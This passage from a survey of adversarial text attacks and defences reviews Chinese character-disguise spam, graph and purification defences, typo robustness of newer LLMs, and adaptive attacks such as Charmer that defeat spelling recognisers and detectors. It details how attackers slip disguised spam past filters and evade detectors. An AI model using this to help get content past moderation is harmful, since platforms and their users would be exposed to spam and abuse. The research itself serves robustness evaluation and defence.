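AdvGraph brought accuracy on texts that users had disguised almost back to the level for unaltered text. However, all of these texts were spam or unfavourable, so the test only measures how often the classifier detects one label. A classifier that treated every odd character as a sign of spam would do very well on it. Ruling this out would require testing on harmless comments with unusual or mistyped characters.

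The spelling corrector's benefit depended heavily on the type of test. It raised TextCNN's accuracy on disguised spam by 12.8 points, but when the attacker could probe the corrector and classifier together, it restored at most 5% of the lost accuracy in any of the four comparisons. AdvGraph restored 39% to 50%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean text.

A spammer would still get about 40% of advertisements past the BiLSTM with AdvGraph, with an average of two changes in each, which is a high success rate against a spam filter. If the outcomes were independent, a spammer with three advertisements would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through, and could then post it many times. A real spammer would usually see only whether the site had blocked a comment, not the classifier's confidence, which makes the search harder. But the experiment used only one attack program, and a better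 search or a fifth change could only raise the success rate.

### A larger graph for BERT

In *RoChBert*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) extended the method to BERT and found several weaknesses in the original graph. The image network relies too much on layout. It rates 微 and 徵 as similar because both have three parts side by side, but misses the similarity between 微 and 薇, where 微 sits under an extra part.

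RoChBert therefore also compares the pen-stroke sequences of two characters and counts the strokes in the longest run they share. Its graph has 7,707 characters and 109,706 edges, of which 32,894 represent similar sound and 81,108 similar shape. These add up to more than the total because about 4,300 pairs are similar in both ways.

RoChBert also uses further layers to let the graph information interact with BERT's own representation, instead of only joining the two outputs. It then adds attacked texts to the training data. A search for a successful attack usually produces several partly altered texts, and RoChBert trains on those too, so it needs fewer searches.

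The table shows results, in percentages, for BERT under a version of TextBugger that replaces characters with similar ones and alters at most 20% of each text. Zhang and colleagues computed the attacks on each system directly. ChnSentiCorp contains product and hotel reviews, DMSC contains Douban film reviews, and THUCNews contains news texts. OCNLI is a natural language inference task.

| Data | Clean, BERT | Clean, RoChBert | Attack success, BERT | Attack success, RoChBert | Restored share |
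|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | 95.3 | 95.8 | 69.3 | 34.9 | 50 |
| DMSC | 93.0 | 92.8 | 60.2 | 29.2 | 51 |
| THUCNews | 98.1 | 98.0 | 43.2 | 9.1 | 79 |
| OCNLI | 71.6 | 67.3 | 36.0 | 24.2 | 20 |

This is the strongest adaptive result among the later defences of this kind. On DMSC, a spelling corrector made BERT slightly easier to attack, raising the attack success rate from 60.2% to 63.2%. Zhang and colleagues' claim that RoChBert keeps accuracy on ordinary text holds for the first three datasets but not for OCNLI, where accuracy fell by more than four points.

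The graph alone gave BERT little protection. With no limit on the number of changes, TextBugger succeeded against BERT on 78.8% of DMSC reviews. Joining the graph embeddings to BERT's output, much as AdvGraph does, lowered this to 71.5%, while the complete system lowered it to 36.4%. AdvGraph's large gains on small classifiers therefore don't show that the same design would protect a larger model equally well.

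The protection also depends partly on training with the same attack the model later faces. Zhang and colleagues trained one version on TextBugger's texts and attacked it with PWWS, adapted to use similar characters. On THUCNews, the attack succeeded 81.1% of the time when changes were unlimited, almost as often as against undefended BERT. With the 20% limit, the defence reduced the success rate from 25.6% to 7.0%, so it mainly forced the attacker to alter more of the text.

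### Listing or restoring possible originals

Another option is to give the model the candidate originals themselves. The system in *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (Xiong, Qing and colleagues, 2024), called CHANGE, works in three steps:

1. A language model flags the characters that are least probable in their context.
2. The program looks up each flagged character in a graph of similar sounds and shapes, and appends the possible originals to the text.
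3. A mask limits each appended candidate to exchanging information with the character it might replace, so that wrong candidates do less harm to the rest of the sentence.

Further training on altered text teaches the model to use these lists. On news headlines, an attack based on the graph cut the F1 score of a Chinese BERT model from 54.0% to 50.7%, and CHANGE raised it to 53.9%. Under Argot, a separate attack designed for Chinese, CHANGE raised the score from 49.6% to 52.9%. CHANGE therefore recovered 96% and 73% of the loss, but neither attack had lowered the score much, and the first used the same graph as the defence.

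Xiong and colleagues also tested CHANGE on real messages, where 90% of the harmful ones contained disguises. The share of harmful messages detected rose from 91.3% to 94.7%. The test set had only about 200 harmful messages, so the gain is roughly seven more detected.

Ma and colleagues do restore the original word, but only if it belongs to a list of known abusive terms. Their program, C²TU, compares every short string in a text with the terms of the same length, and keeps those where each pair of characters sounds similar. Many of these matches are harmless. For example, 干净 ("clean") sounds like 杠精 ("troll"). A language model therefore compares the original sentence *X* with the version *X′* that contains the abusive term:

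log *P*(*X*) − log *P*(*X′*)

If the result is negative, the abusive version is more probable. The program makes the replacement that raises the probability most, recalculates the scores in the new context, and repeats until no replacement makes the sentence more probable.

On ToxiCloakCN, a collection of disguised offensive texts, C²TU corrected 81.4% of sentences without any error, compared with 63.6% for Simple-CSC, a general Chinese spelling corrector, and 25.0% for GPT-4o. Filtering with the language model raised the share of proposed character changes that were right from 9.7% to 90.4%, but it also rejected some correct restorations, which lowered the share of disguised characters restored from 77.8% to 64.1%. An attacker who knows which insults are on C²TU's list can choose one that isn't.

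### Disguises outside the graph

Users also replace characters with Latin letters or digits, as Guo, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lost in Pronunciation*. The digit 4 ("sì") can stand for 死 ("sǐ", "to die"), so a filter has to determine whether it represents a number or a sound. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes another substitution, the use of traditional characters in simplified text, such as 樂 for 乐. AdvGraph could include traditional characters by adding edges, but letters and digits need new nodes.

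*MMBERT* (Xue, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses images and speech instead of a graph. It renders each word as an image and the text as synthetic speech, then converts both into embeddings that a modified BERT processes together with the text. During training, the model learns to match the image and speech embeddings of a disguised text to the embeddings of the undisguised one. On ToxiCloakCN, MMBERT reached 94.3% accuracy, against 80.6% for BERT and 86.3% for ChineseBERT, which also uses the shape and sound of characters. However, the test was static, and the training and test texts came from the same collection.

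Larger general-purpose models still have trouble with altered characters. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as moderators of Chinese text. One kind of disguise splits a character into its parts, so that 加 becomes 力口, and the other uses similar symbols from another script, such as the Japanese カロ. Two annotators identified 99.1% of the original characters when shown the altered ones without context.

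When the texts were disguised, the models kept only 75.7% of their correct decisions, and the share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, because the disguises also changed some wrong decisions into right ones. Many of the lost decisions may therefore have been borderline. Altering the words that determined the label did more damage than altering the surrounding text.

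Warning the models about disguised characters raised the share of correct decisions they kept by only 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points when the input was text. Showing the text as an image raised that share from 76.2% to 80.7% for symbols from other scripts, but lowered it from 83.6% to 78.1% for split characters. These comparisons are approximate because only 10 of the 12 models accept images.

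## Rewriting the text with a language model

A graph of similar words or characters covers only the substitutions its builders thought of. A language model can rewrite any text without a list of substitutions, and may undo an attack even if nothing identifies the altered words. Researchers call this purification, a term from defences for image classifiers that add random noise to an image and then remove the noise and the attack together. A 2022 method masks random words and uses BERT to fill them in, and a 2024 method asks a chat model to restore the whole text. Both teams tested only word-level attacks, so it is unknown how well either method undoes misspellings.

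### Masking and refilling words

BERT learned language by predicting hidden words from the words around them. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, turned this ability into a defence:

1. Make ten copies of the text.
2. In each copy, replace some randomly chosen words with masks, and insert extra masks at random places.
3. Have BERT fill each mask with a word that fits the context.
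4. Run the classifier on each refilled copy and average the results.

If *x̂*ᵢ is the *i*-th refilled copy and *f*(*x̂*ᵢ) the list of probabilities the classifier gives to the labels, the system computes

(1/10) · (*f*(*x̂*₁) + … + *f*(*x̂*₁₀))

and picks the label with the highest average. A single BERT model does both jobs. It trains on masked and unmasked texts, with one loss for the label and another for the missing words. The training also shifts the embeddings in harmful directions, much as FreeLB does.

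Each text takes ten runs to refill and ten to classify, compared with one for an undefended classifier. An attacker who tests edits on the defended system has to wait for these runs too. This made attacks so slow that Li and colleagues used only 100 texts for their more detailed experiments.

The table shows BERT's accuracy under attacks computed against the whole system. The third column gives the number of candidate replacements for each word.

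| Data | Attack | Replacements | No defence (%) | Purification (%) | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | TextFooler | 12 | 20.4 | 81.5 | 83% |
| IMDb | BERT-Attack | 12 | 18.5 | 76.7 | 77% |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 50 | 2.8 | 51.0 | 53% |
| IMDb | BERT-Attack | 48 | 3.2 | 44.5 | 45% |
| AG-News | TextFooler | 12 | 32.8 | 61.5 | 48% |
| AG-News | BERT-Attack | 12 | 34.3 | 49.7 | 27% |
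| AG-News | TextFooler | 50 | 19.4 | 34.9 | 21% |
| AG-News | BERT-Attack | 48 | 14.1 | 22.5 | 11% |

Accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly, from 94.1% to 93.0% on IMDb and from 92.0% to 90.6% on AG-News. The protection was much weaker on AG-News, where texts average 40 words compared with 220 on IMDb, and against attacks with more replacements to choose from. Li and colleagues argue that the larger choice of replacements seriously damages the meaning of the texts. If so, the original labels may no longer be correct for some of them.

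FreeLB++ had already come within six points of the 51.0% and 44.5% on IMDb with one run per text. Its tests set different limits on the attacks, so it is unclear whether the extra 19 runs add any protection.

Averaging over several copies greatly improves accuracy under attack. In a test on 100 IMDb reviews with 12 replacements per word, accuracy under TextFooler was 86% with ten copies and 63% with one. When an ordinary BERT did the refilling and a separate classifier chose the label, the figures were 72% and 20%. A likely reason is that the masks fall in different places each time, so every query gives the attacker another chance of a wrong answer, and averaging makes these errors rarer.

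Using more than ten copies brought no further improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that averaging over more copies also smooths the classifier's confidence scores, which helps the attacker compare replacements. If so, part of the protection comes from noise in the scores, and an attacker could reduce that noise by repeating each query.

With a single copy, inserting masks raised accuracy under TextFooler from 42% to 63%, even though an added word can't remove an altered one. The defence therefore seems to work partly by disturbing the text, not just by removing the attacker's words. This fits the hypothesis, mentioned earlier for DISP, that attacks push a text only just past the boundary between two labels.

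One of the published examples is a review whose writer claims to have enough "common logical sense to know that oil can not last forever". BERT classified it as positive with 93.2% confidence. TextFooler reduced this to 38.3% with a few replacements, such as "possess" for "have". Against the defended system, TextFooler changed far more words, producing "I know the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless", but the system still classified the review as positive with 80.1% confidence. The refilled copies did not restore the original text. One changed "endless" back to "forever", but another had the reviewer "working out of bed on powerboards", where the original complained of running out of space on them.

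### Asking a chat model to restore the text

In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) replaced the masks with a request to the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They used TextFooler to alter texts so that they fooled a BERT classifier, then prompted GPT-3.5 to rewrite each altered text before BERT classified it. Each text requires one run of BERT and one call to a much larger model.

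With 12 replacements per word, accuracy was 79.3% on IMDb and 83.6% on AG-News. With 50, it was 73.5% and 81.3%. These figures are far higher than those for masked purification, but they don't measure a usable defence, because the method needs the correct label, and a system that already had it would not need a classifier. The prompt gave GPT-3.5 both that label and the wrong one that BERT had chosen, and asked for a sentence that BERT would classify correctly.

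Moraffah and colleagues also tried two other prompts on AG-News. Without the instruction to produce a sentence that fits the correct label, accuracy was 78.0%, and they conclude that the method works almost as well when the correct label is unknown. This conclusion follows only if the prompt no longer contained either the correct label or the wrong one. The wrong label rules out one option, and on IMDb, which has only two labels, that leaves only the correct one.

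The last prompt asked only for a paraphrase of the altered text, as a real system could. Accuracy was 52.7%. The undefended figure used for comparison, taken from the 2022 work, is 19.4%, so paraphrasing restored roughly 44% of the lost accuracy. But this test was static, so TextFooler didn't have to find replacements that would still work after paraphrasing, whereas the attacks on masked purification had to work despite the refilling. The two defences therefore can't be ranked on these results.

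The published clean accuracy of 95.1% on AG-News is also BERT's score on the original texts, not on versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show how rewriting harmless text affects accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication from a different kind of test. It measured how small changes to a question affect language models, and used GPT-4o to paraphrase unaltered questions from six multiple-choice tests. Even with the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase, seven of the eight models lost no more than 1.2 points on average, while GPT-5 lost 5.7.

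### Fluent rewrites that are wrong

A rewrite can read well and still reverse the writer's meaning. In one AG-News report, US consumer prices dropped because "a sharp run up in energy costs reversed". TextFooler changed "reversed" to "quashed", along with several other words. In GPT-3.5's rewrite, prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs", the opposite cause. BERT still labelled the report as business news with 99.9% confidence, because the topic had not changed. In an inference task, the same mistake could change the correct answer.

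It can change the label of a review too, as when DISP replaced a misspelled "funny" with "silly".

Rewriting can also remove names and details. In another test, TextFooler altered the same report more heavily, and GPT-3.5 reduced it to a sentence about lower prices and slower interest rate rises, omitting "Washington", "Reuters", "U.S.", "July" and "eight months". A topic classifier doesn't need these details, but a system that compares two reports may.

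The attacker's words can also mislead the model that does the repair. In a headline about an email scam, TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "deception battalion massa". GPT-3.5 treated this phrase as part of the story and kept it, writing about a scam "targeting their deception battalion massa". BERT still returned to the correct label, science, when given the repaired text.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) documents similar failures in a model built for correction. Korean writes each syllable as a block of two or more letters called jamo. A typing slip can turn one syllable into another valid one, as when 감 loses its last letter and becomes 가, or break the block apart. KoGEC, a corrector adapted from translation models, perfectly restored a misspelled exam question about the cost of tangible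 assets. It left all the errors in a question about stock dividends, where the misspelled syllables were still valid. It turned a heavily garbled question about "accounting information" into a fluent question about "information", with the subject missing.

On mathematics problems, KoGEC returned empty or endlessly repeating text even when the original had no errors. A repair step can therefore break inputs that the main model would have handled easily.

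### Chosen edits against Llama 2

A large language model can also classify a text without repairing it first. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested whether size alone would protect such a model. They attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B with a faster version of Charmer, which tries every character at only one position per edit. To choose the position, the attack masks each token in turn to find the one that matters most, then tests positions in and around it. It measures success by the probability that Llama 2 gives each label as the next token.

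For comparison, they ran DeepWordBug, which also looks for the most important words but then puts a random typo in each.

| Task | Charmer, success (%) | Charmer, average edits | DeepWordBug, success (%) | DeepWordBug, average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.5 | 2.6 | 50.8 | 5.2 |
| QNLI | 93.5 | 2.4 | 49.9 | 3.9 |
| RTE | 97.1 | 1.7 | 51.0 | 2.7 |

Choosing both the typo and its position almost doubled the success rate and took far fewer edits. Llama 2 was barely harder to fool than BERT, which is about one sixtieth of its size. The fast version of Charmer needed less than one additional edit on average for each task.

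Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its success rates are out of date. Newer work has also found a gap between random and chosen edits, although in small models. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) picked random positions in a text and used gradients to find the most harmful replacement token for each. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models (four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5 with up to 1.5 billion parameters).

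### Random errors and newer models

Most tests from 2026 insert errors at random, so they show how a model copes with careless typing, not with an attacker.

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They changed the words of multiple-choice questions in several ways, including typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. The most harmful kind of change lowered average accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5, and between 7.1 and 9.4 for the open models. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about 2%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made its result worse. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models.

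The two commercial models lost much less accuracy from changes around the question than from changes inside it. Adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end lowered accuracy by up to 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5, compared with 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Among small models, neither size nor accuracy on clean text reliably predicts robustness. *LANTERN* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as typos increased, and that larger models had no consistent advantage. On GPQA, a much harder science test, there was no clear trend. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested how well 41 models with up to nine billion parameters sorted 500 voice-assistant requests into 60 categories. Among the 28 models with accuracy above 30% on clean text, random typos lowered accuracy by between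 1.3 and 25.9 points.

Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate of these models on clean requests, fell from 71.8% to 60.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the smallest loss, from 62.4% to 61.1%, which put the two almost level. That small loss may be partly luck, because 1.3 points is only six or seven requests and Ganesh and colleagues generated only one set of typos.

A typing error can do more damage in Japanese than in English because people usually type words in Latin letters, which software called an input method editor converts to Japanese characters. Typing "sanak" for "sanka" ("participation") produces 三亜k, which is meaningless. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, added five kinds of error to 384 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average for 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, including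 GPT-OSS-20B and several trained specifically for Japanese.

| Error | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9 |
| Two keys in the wrong order | 56.2 |
| One wrong key | 54.2 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5 |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9 |
| Wide versions of Latin letters and digits | 61.0 |

Replacing words with others that sound the same did almost no harm, although it can change the meaning completely. In a question about which Nintendo console has an eight-button controller "as of 2024", the converter replaced "currently" with "original sin" (both are "genzai" in Japanese), and the answer was still correct. Yet similar-sounding characters were an effective disguise for Chinese spam. This is probably because spammers replace the words that give the message away, while a random error usually changes a word that the answer doesn't depend on.

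Lee and Lee altered between 5% and 25% of the syllables in 35,030 Korean exam questions and tested four models with 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters. The largest drop in score was 10.0 points, for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B. Missing spaces made almost no difference. Two larger models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, showed the same pattern. In a collection of about 730,000 real Korean input errors, half involved a missing space, so ordinary typing errors should do less harm than the worst cases in the tests.

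### Correcting first or reasoning longer

With random typos, a repair step can recover only a few points for most of these models, and its own mistakes may easily lose as many. Lee and Lee ran KoGEC before each of their four smaller models, and it lowered accuracy in 15 of 20 combinations of model and error type. The English spelling checker that Zhu and colleagues placed before Llama-3.1-8B had no clear benefit either. Neither experiment used a leading model for the repair, and a better one might make fewer mistakes.

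Telling the models that a question might contain typos also made little difference to their exam results. Asking them to reason step by step before answering did help. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five error rates, for questions with scrambled letters within some syllables. "Routed" is explained below.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Errors, direct | Errors, KoGEC first | Errors, reasoning | Errors, routed |
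|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 41.9 | 45.2 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 47.2 | 49.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.8 | 44.7 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 | 57.1 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 53.7 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 47.3 |

Reasoning also raised accuracy on clean questions, so most of the gain was unrelated to typos. For three of the four models, the gap between clean and misspelled questions widened. Romanou and colleagues found a similarly small effect in English. Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under typos, deleted common words and extra spaces only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

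Reasoning also takes many more output tokens, so Lee and Lee developed a way to use it only where a typo is likely. For each model, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish clean questions from misspelled ones. The probe's input is *h*, the model's internal vector at the last token of the question, taken from the layer where the two kinds of question differ most. If the probe's estimate *P*(typo | *h*) reaches a set threshold, the model reasons step by step. Otherwise, it answers directly.

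This routing kept most of the gain from reasoning on these errors and shortened the output by about 37% on average. To check that the probe was choosing well, Lee and Lee sent the same number of randomly chosen questions to reasoning. The probe beat random selection by up to 2.3 points at the highest error rate, but made almost no difference at the lowest. The probe also needs access to the model's internal vectors, which companies usually do not provide when they offer their models only over the internet.

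## What remains when the attacker knows the defence

Most attack programs stop at the first edit that causes a misclassification. The altered text is then usually only just past the boundary between two labels, and almost any further change may push it back, as suggested earlier for DISP's results on IMDb. Recovery defences change the text before it reaches the classifier, so in a static test they can restore the right label without undoing the attacker's edit.

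The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so the classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. Suppose an attack lowers the margin from 0.60 to 0.35, then to 0.10, then to −0.05, and stops there. Any greedy search ends in a similar way, because the final margin can't be further below zero than the last edit moved it. If replacing an unrelated word shifts the margin by 0.10 in a random direction, it has an even chance of correcting this text. The same shift would not change the answer for the original text, whose margin was 0.60.

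A defence that altered words at random would seem to repair attacks while doing little harm to ordinary text. But an attacker who can query the whole system can keep editing the text until the system gives the wrong answer despite the defence.

### Random changes to the text

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, tried four random changes to the text: replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms, inserting neutral adverbs before verbs, having a language model replace one part of the sentence, and translating the text into another language and back. The table gives BERT's accuracy on SST-2, in percent, for synonyms and back-translation. On unaltered text, BERT scored 92.6% undefended, 90.5% with random synonyms and 91.5% with back-translation.

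| Attack | No defence | Synonyms, static | Synonyms, adaptive | Back-translation, static | Back-translation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 19.8 | 68.5 | 63.6 | 72.1 | 58.0 |
| TextFooler | 36.2 | 59.6 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 36.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8 | 35.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 8.5 |

Back-translation did best in the static test but gave no protection against the two word-level attacks in the adaptive test. Against TextFooler, it restored 72% of the lost accuracy when the experimenters replayed old attacks, and none when the attack program could query the whole system. Wang and colleagues explain that the translation model is itself a neural network, which an attack can mislead. The model also probably translates the same text the same way each time, so the attack program can search for edits that survive translation.

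Random synonyms, by contrast, protected better against word-level attacks in the adaptive test. The attack program chooses edits by comparing the scores they produce, and random replacements make those scores noisy, so it often picks a poor edit. The results for DeepWordBug, the only character-level attack, are harder to interpret because a spelling checker processed every text first. In the static test, accuracy was between 68.3% and 72.1% with all four kinds of random change, which suggests that much of the protection came from the checker.

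An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging. Wang and colleagues let the two word-level attacks score each candidate by its average over five random versions, which cuts the noise to 1/√5, or 45%, of its original size. They tested this on a combined system, in which a detector checks every text and the program replaces words only in flagged texts. Averaging lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 72.3% to 65.8% on SST-2 and from 89.2% to 87.3% on IMDb. Wang and colleagues take these small drops as evidence that the defence is robust. However, averaging over more versions would have left less noise, and the test did not include character-level attacks.

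The attacker can also avoid setting off the detector, in which case the combined system passes the text to the classifier unchanged. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues attacked undefended BERT but accepted only altered texts that the detector rated less than 50% likely to be an attack. TextFooler still succeeded on 35.9% of the SST-2 sentences that BERT had classified correctly. If the same texts fool the combined system, its accuracy is about 92.6% × (1 − 0.359), or 59%. The last column below gives the same estimate for all four datasets. These figures are approximate because the combined system's classifier had some additional training on randomly changed text.

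| Data | Clean, BERT (%) | TextFooler with averaging (%) | TextFooler avoiding the detector, estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.6 | 65.8 | 59 |
| MR | 86.2 | 60.1 | 52 |
| IMDb | 92.4 | 87.3 | 54 |
| MNLI | 84.0 | 63.4 | 46 |

On IMDb, the published adaptive test seems to have overstated accuracy by more than 30 points, because it targeted the random replacements but not the detector. Misspellings are easier to detect than synonyms. With the same restriction, DeepWordBug succeeded on only 2.3% of SST-2 sentences, but on 28.6% of IMDb examples and 33.5% of MNLI examples.

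### Attacking a text that someone has already attacked

RAPID, a system by Yang and Li (2024), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, replaces the random changes with deliberate ones:

1. The classifier has a second output that estimates whether someone has altered the text. It learns this from examples produced by three word-level attacks.
2. If the text seems altered, RAPID runs the attack program PWWS on it, which replaces words until the classifier changes its answer.
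3. RAPID produces three such versions and compares the classifier's internal representations of them. It outputs the label of the version that is most similar to the others.

In one example, an attack replaces "exploration" with "investigation" in "the most intriguing exploration of alienation". RAPID then replaces "intriguing" with "interesting", which restores the original label even though "investigation" is still there.

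The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. BAE is a word-level attack that uses BERT to suggest replacements. Clean accuracy with RAPID was 91.7% on SST-2 and 94.3% on AG-News.

| Data | Attack | No defence | RAPID, static | RAPID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | PWWS | 23.4 | 89.9 | 83.5 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 16.2 | 89.7 | 83.7 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 35.2 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| AG-News | PWWS | 32.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 |
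| AG-News | TextFooler | 50.5 | 92.1 | 89.1 |
| AG-News | BAE | 74.8 | 93.6 | 86.6 |

These figures are much higher than those for other recovery defences, but on SST-2 the repair step adds almost nothing. SST-2 has only two labels, so changing the label of a text that fooled the classifier always gives the right one. A rule that flipped the label of every flagged text would do the same without any attack program. As expected, Yang and Li report that RAPID repaired between 98.6% and 99.9% of the altered SST-2 texts it had identified. The results on AG-News are more informative because it has four labels. RAPID repaired about 96% of the texts it had identified there, so the nearest boundary was nearly always the one the attacker had just crossed.

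RAPID's accuracy therefore depends mainly on its detector. Yang and Li's adaptive test uses the averaging method of Wang and colleagues, which helps an attacker deal with random scores but does not search for altered texts that the detector misses. Results for attacks absent from the detector's training give some idea of what such a search might achieve. In a static test against one of these attacks, CLARE, which can insert words as well as replace them, accuracy on SST-2 was 65.3% because the detector identified only 62.5% of the altered texts.

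RAPID's detector identified 95.4% of the SST-2 texts misspelled by DeepWordBug, which was also absent from the training. Accuracy rose from 30.7% to 81.9%, recovering 84% of the loss. This test was static too, and DeepWordBug does not search for misspellings that look harmless.

### Charmer against two recovery defences

Spelling recognisers and shared codes don't depend on a detector, and both protected well in tests by their developers. Those tests limited what the attacker could do. Abad Rocamora and colleagues identified five constraints in this earlier work:

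- The attacker edits no word more than once.
- The first character of each word stays the same.
- The last character of each word stays the same.
- Words of fewer than four characters stay unchanged.
- The attacker uses only lowercase English letters.

They ran Charmer on SST-2 against BERT behind Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser, and against a BERT trained on Jones and colleagues' agglomerative codes. The attacks were adaptive and could make up to ten edits per sentence. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, with all five constraints, with each one removed in turn, and with none.

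| Constraints on the attacker | Spelling recogniser | Shared codes |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| Other characters allowed | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| First character can change | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| Last character can change | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| Repeated edits to a word allowed | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| Short words can change | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| None | 100.00 | 100.00 |

With all five constraints in place, accuracy under attack is about 26% for the recogniser and 83% for the codes, compared with 3% for undefended BERT. These figures are clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. The recogniser's figure is far below the 68% that Pruthi and colleagues reported for two edits, so most of its protection disappeared when the attacker could misspell more words. Without the constraints, the recogniser gave no protection. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to defeat it, slightly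 fewer than the 1.47 needed for BERT alone.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not explain why each constraint matters for the codes, but how the codes work suggests a reason for each.

The program that assigned codes considered only misspellings made with ordinary letters. No vocabulary word could produce "char%ming" under those rules, so the string gets the code for unknown words. An attacker can therefore delete any word from the classifier's input with one edit. The encoding also treats spaces as word boundaries, so "char ming" gets two codes, which may both be unrelated to "charming". Removing a space joins two words into a string that probably gets the unknown code.

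The misspellings that define the graph keep a word's first and last letters, so all the words in a cluster share those letters. Changing the first letter therefore almost always takes a word out of its cluster. For example, "charming" can become "harming", which has its own code, or "tharming", which may get the unknown code.

The same argument applies to attacks on the last character, yet their success rate is 17 points lower. This may be because many changes at the end of an English word give another form of the same word, such as "enjoy" for "enjoys". That would leave the attacker with fewer real words of a different meaning.

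**Repeated edits.** A word's code is protected against only one edit. "Bexutixul" is two substitutions from "beautiful" and probably not within one edit of any word, so it should get the unknown code. An attacker with ten edits should therefore be able to turn five long words into the unknown code, which makes Charmer's success rate of 5.46% surprisingly low. The reason may be that Charmer makes one edit at a time and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The first edit in a protected word usually leaves the code and the loss unchanged, so the search has no signal for where a second edit would help. An attack that tried edits in pairs would probably succeed more often.

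Jones and colleagues had already allowed for edits to short words, such as "aut" for "at", when they built the clusters, so letting the attacker make these edits leaves the attack's success rate at 0.96%.

The recogniser fails for related reasons. It was trained only on edits to inner letters, so a changed outer letter is unlike anything in its training data. Short words and repeated edits each raised the attack's success rate by about four percentage points.

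These results can be read as evidence that the guarantee held. Jones and colleagues calculated an exact robust accuracy of 80.7% on SST-2, with a clean accuracy of 83.1%, which implies that no search limited to permitted edits could change more than about 3% of the correct answers. Charmer, following slightly narrower rules, changed 0.96%. The spelling recogniser had no such guarantee, and its measured accuracy fell as soon as the attacker made more edits.

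The other reading is that the rules excluded edits that attackers use. TextBugger, an attack from 2019, inserts spaces into words, and spammers have no reason to leave first letters alone. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that these defences give a false sense of robustness. They reject the argument that outer letters must stay fixed for words to remain readable, because readers can often understand a sentence with one badly damaged word. But allowing first letters to change also permits "harming" for "charming", which alters what the review says. They measured preserved meaning by the similarity between sentence embeddings, which is only a rough substitute for asking readers, and it averaged 0.88 to 0.90 out of 1 for the unconstrained attacks on the two defences.

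Both readings are correct, but it is unclear whether a wider set of rules would leave a usable classifier. Jones and colleagues could add edges for changes to outer letters, but these would link words such as "at" and "it" and make the clusters larger. The codes already lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by more than ten points. A clean-up program could remove a percent sign from the middle of a word before encoding. Extra spaces are harder to correct. Bitton and colleagues' rules recovered only 13% of the accuracy lost to extra spaces.

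A defence can keep some of its benefit in adaptive tests. AdvGraph, for example, kept much of its benefit when TextBugger could query the whole system. But Charmer's results show that the benefit can depend heavily on a single rule about what the attacker may change.

### Setting off a detector on purpose

An attacker may also want a detector to react when it shouldn't. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, considers a website where human moderators check every post that a detector flags as altered. If most flags are useless, the moderators lose time and may stop trusting the detector.

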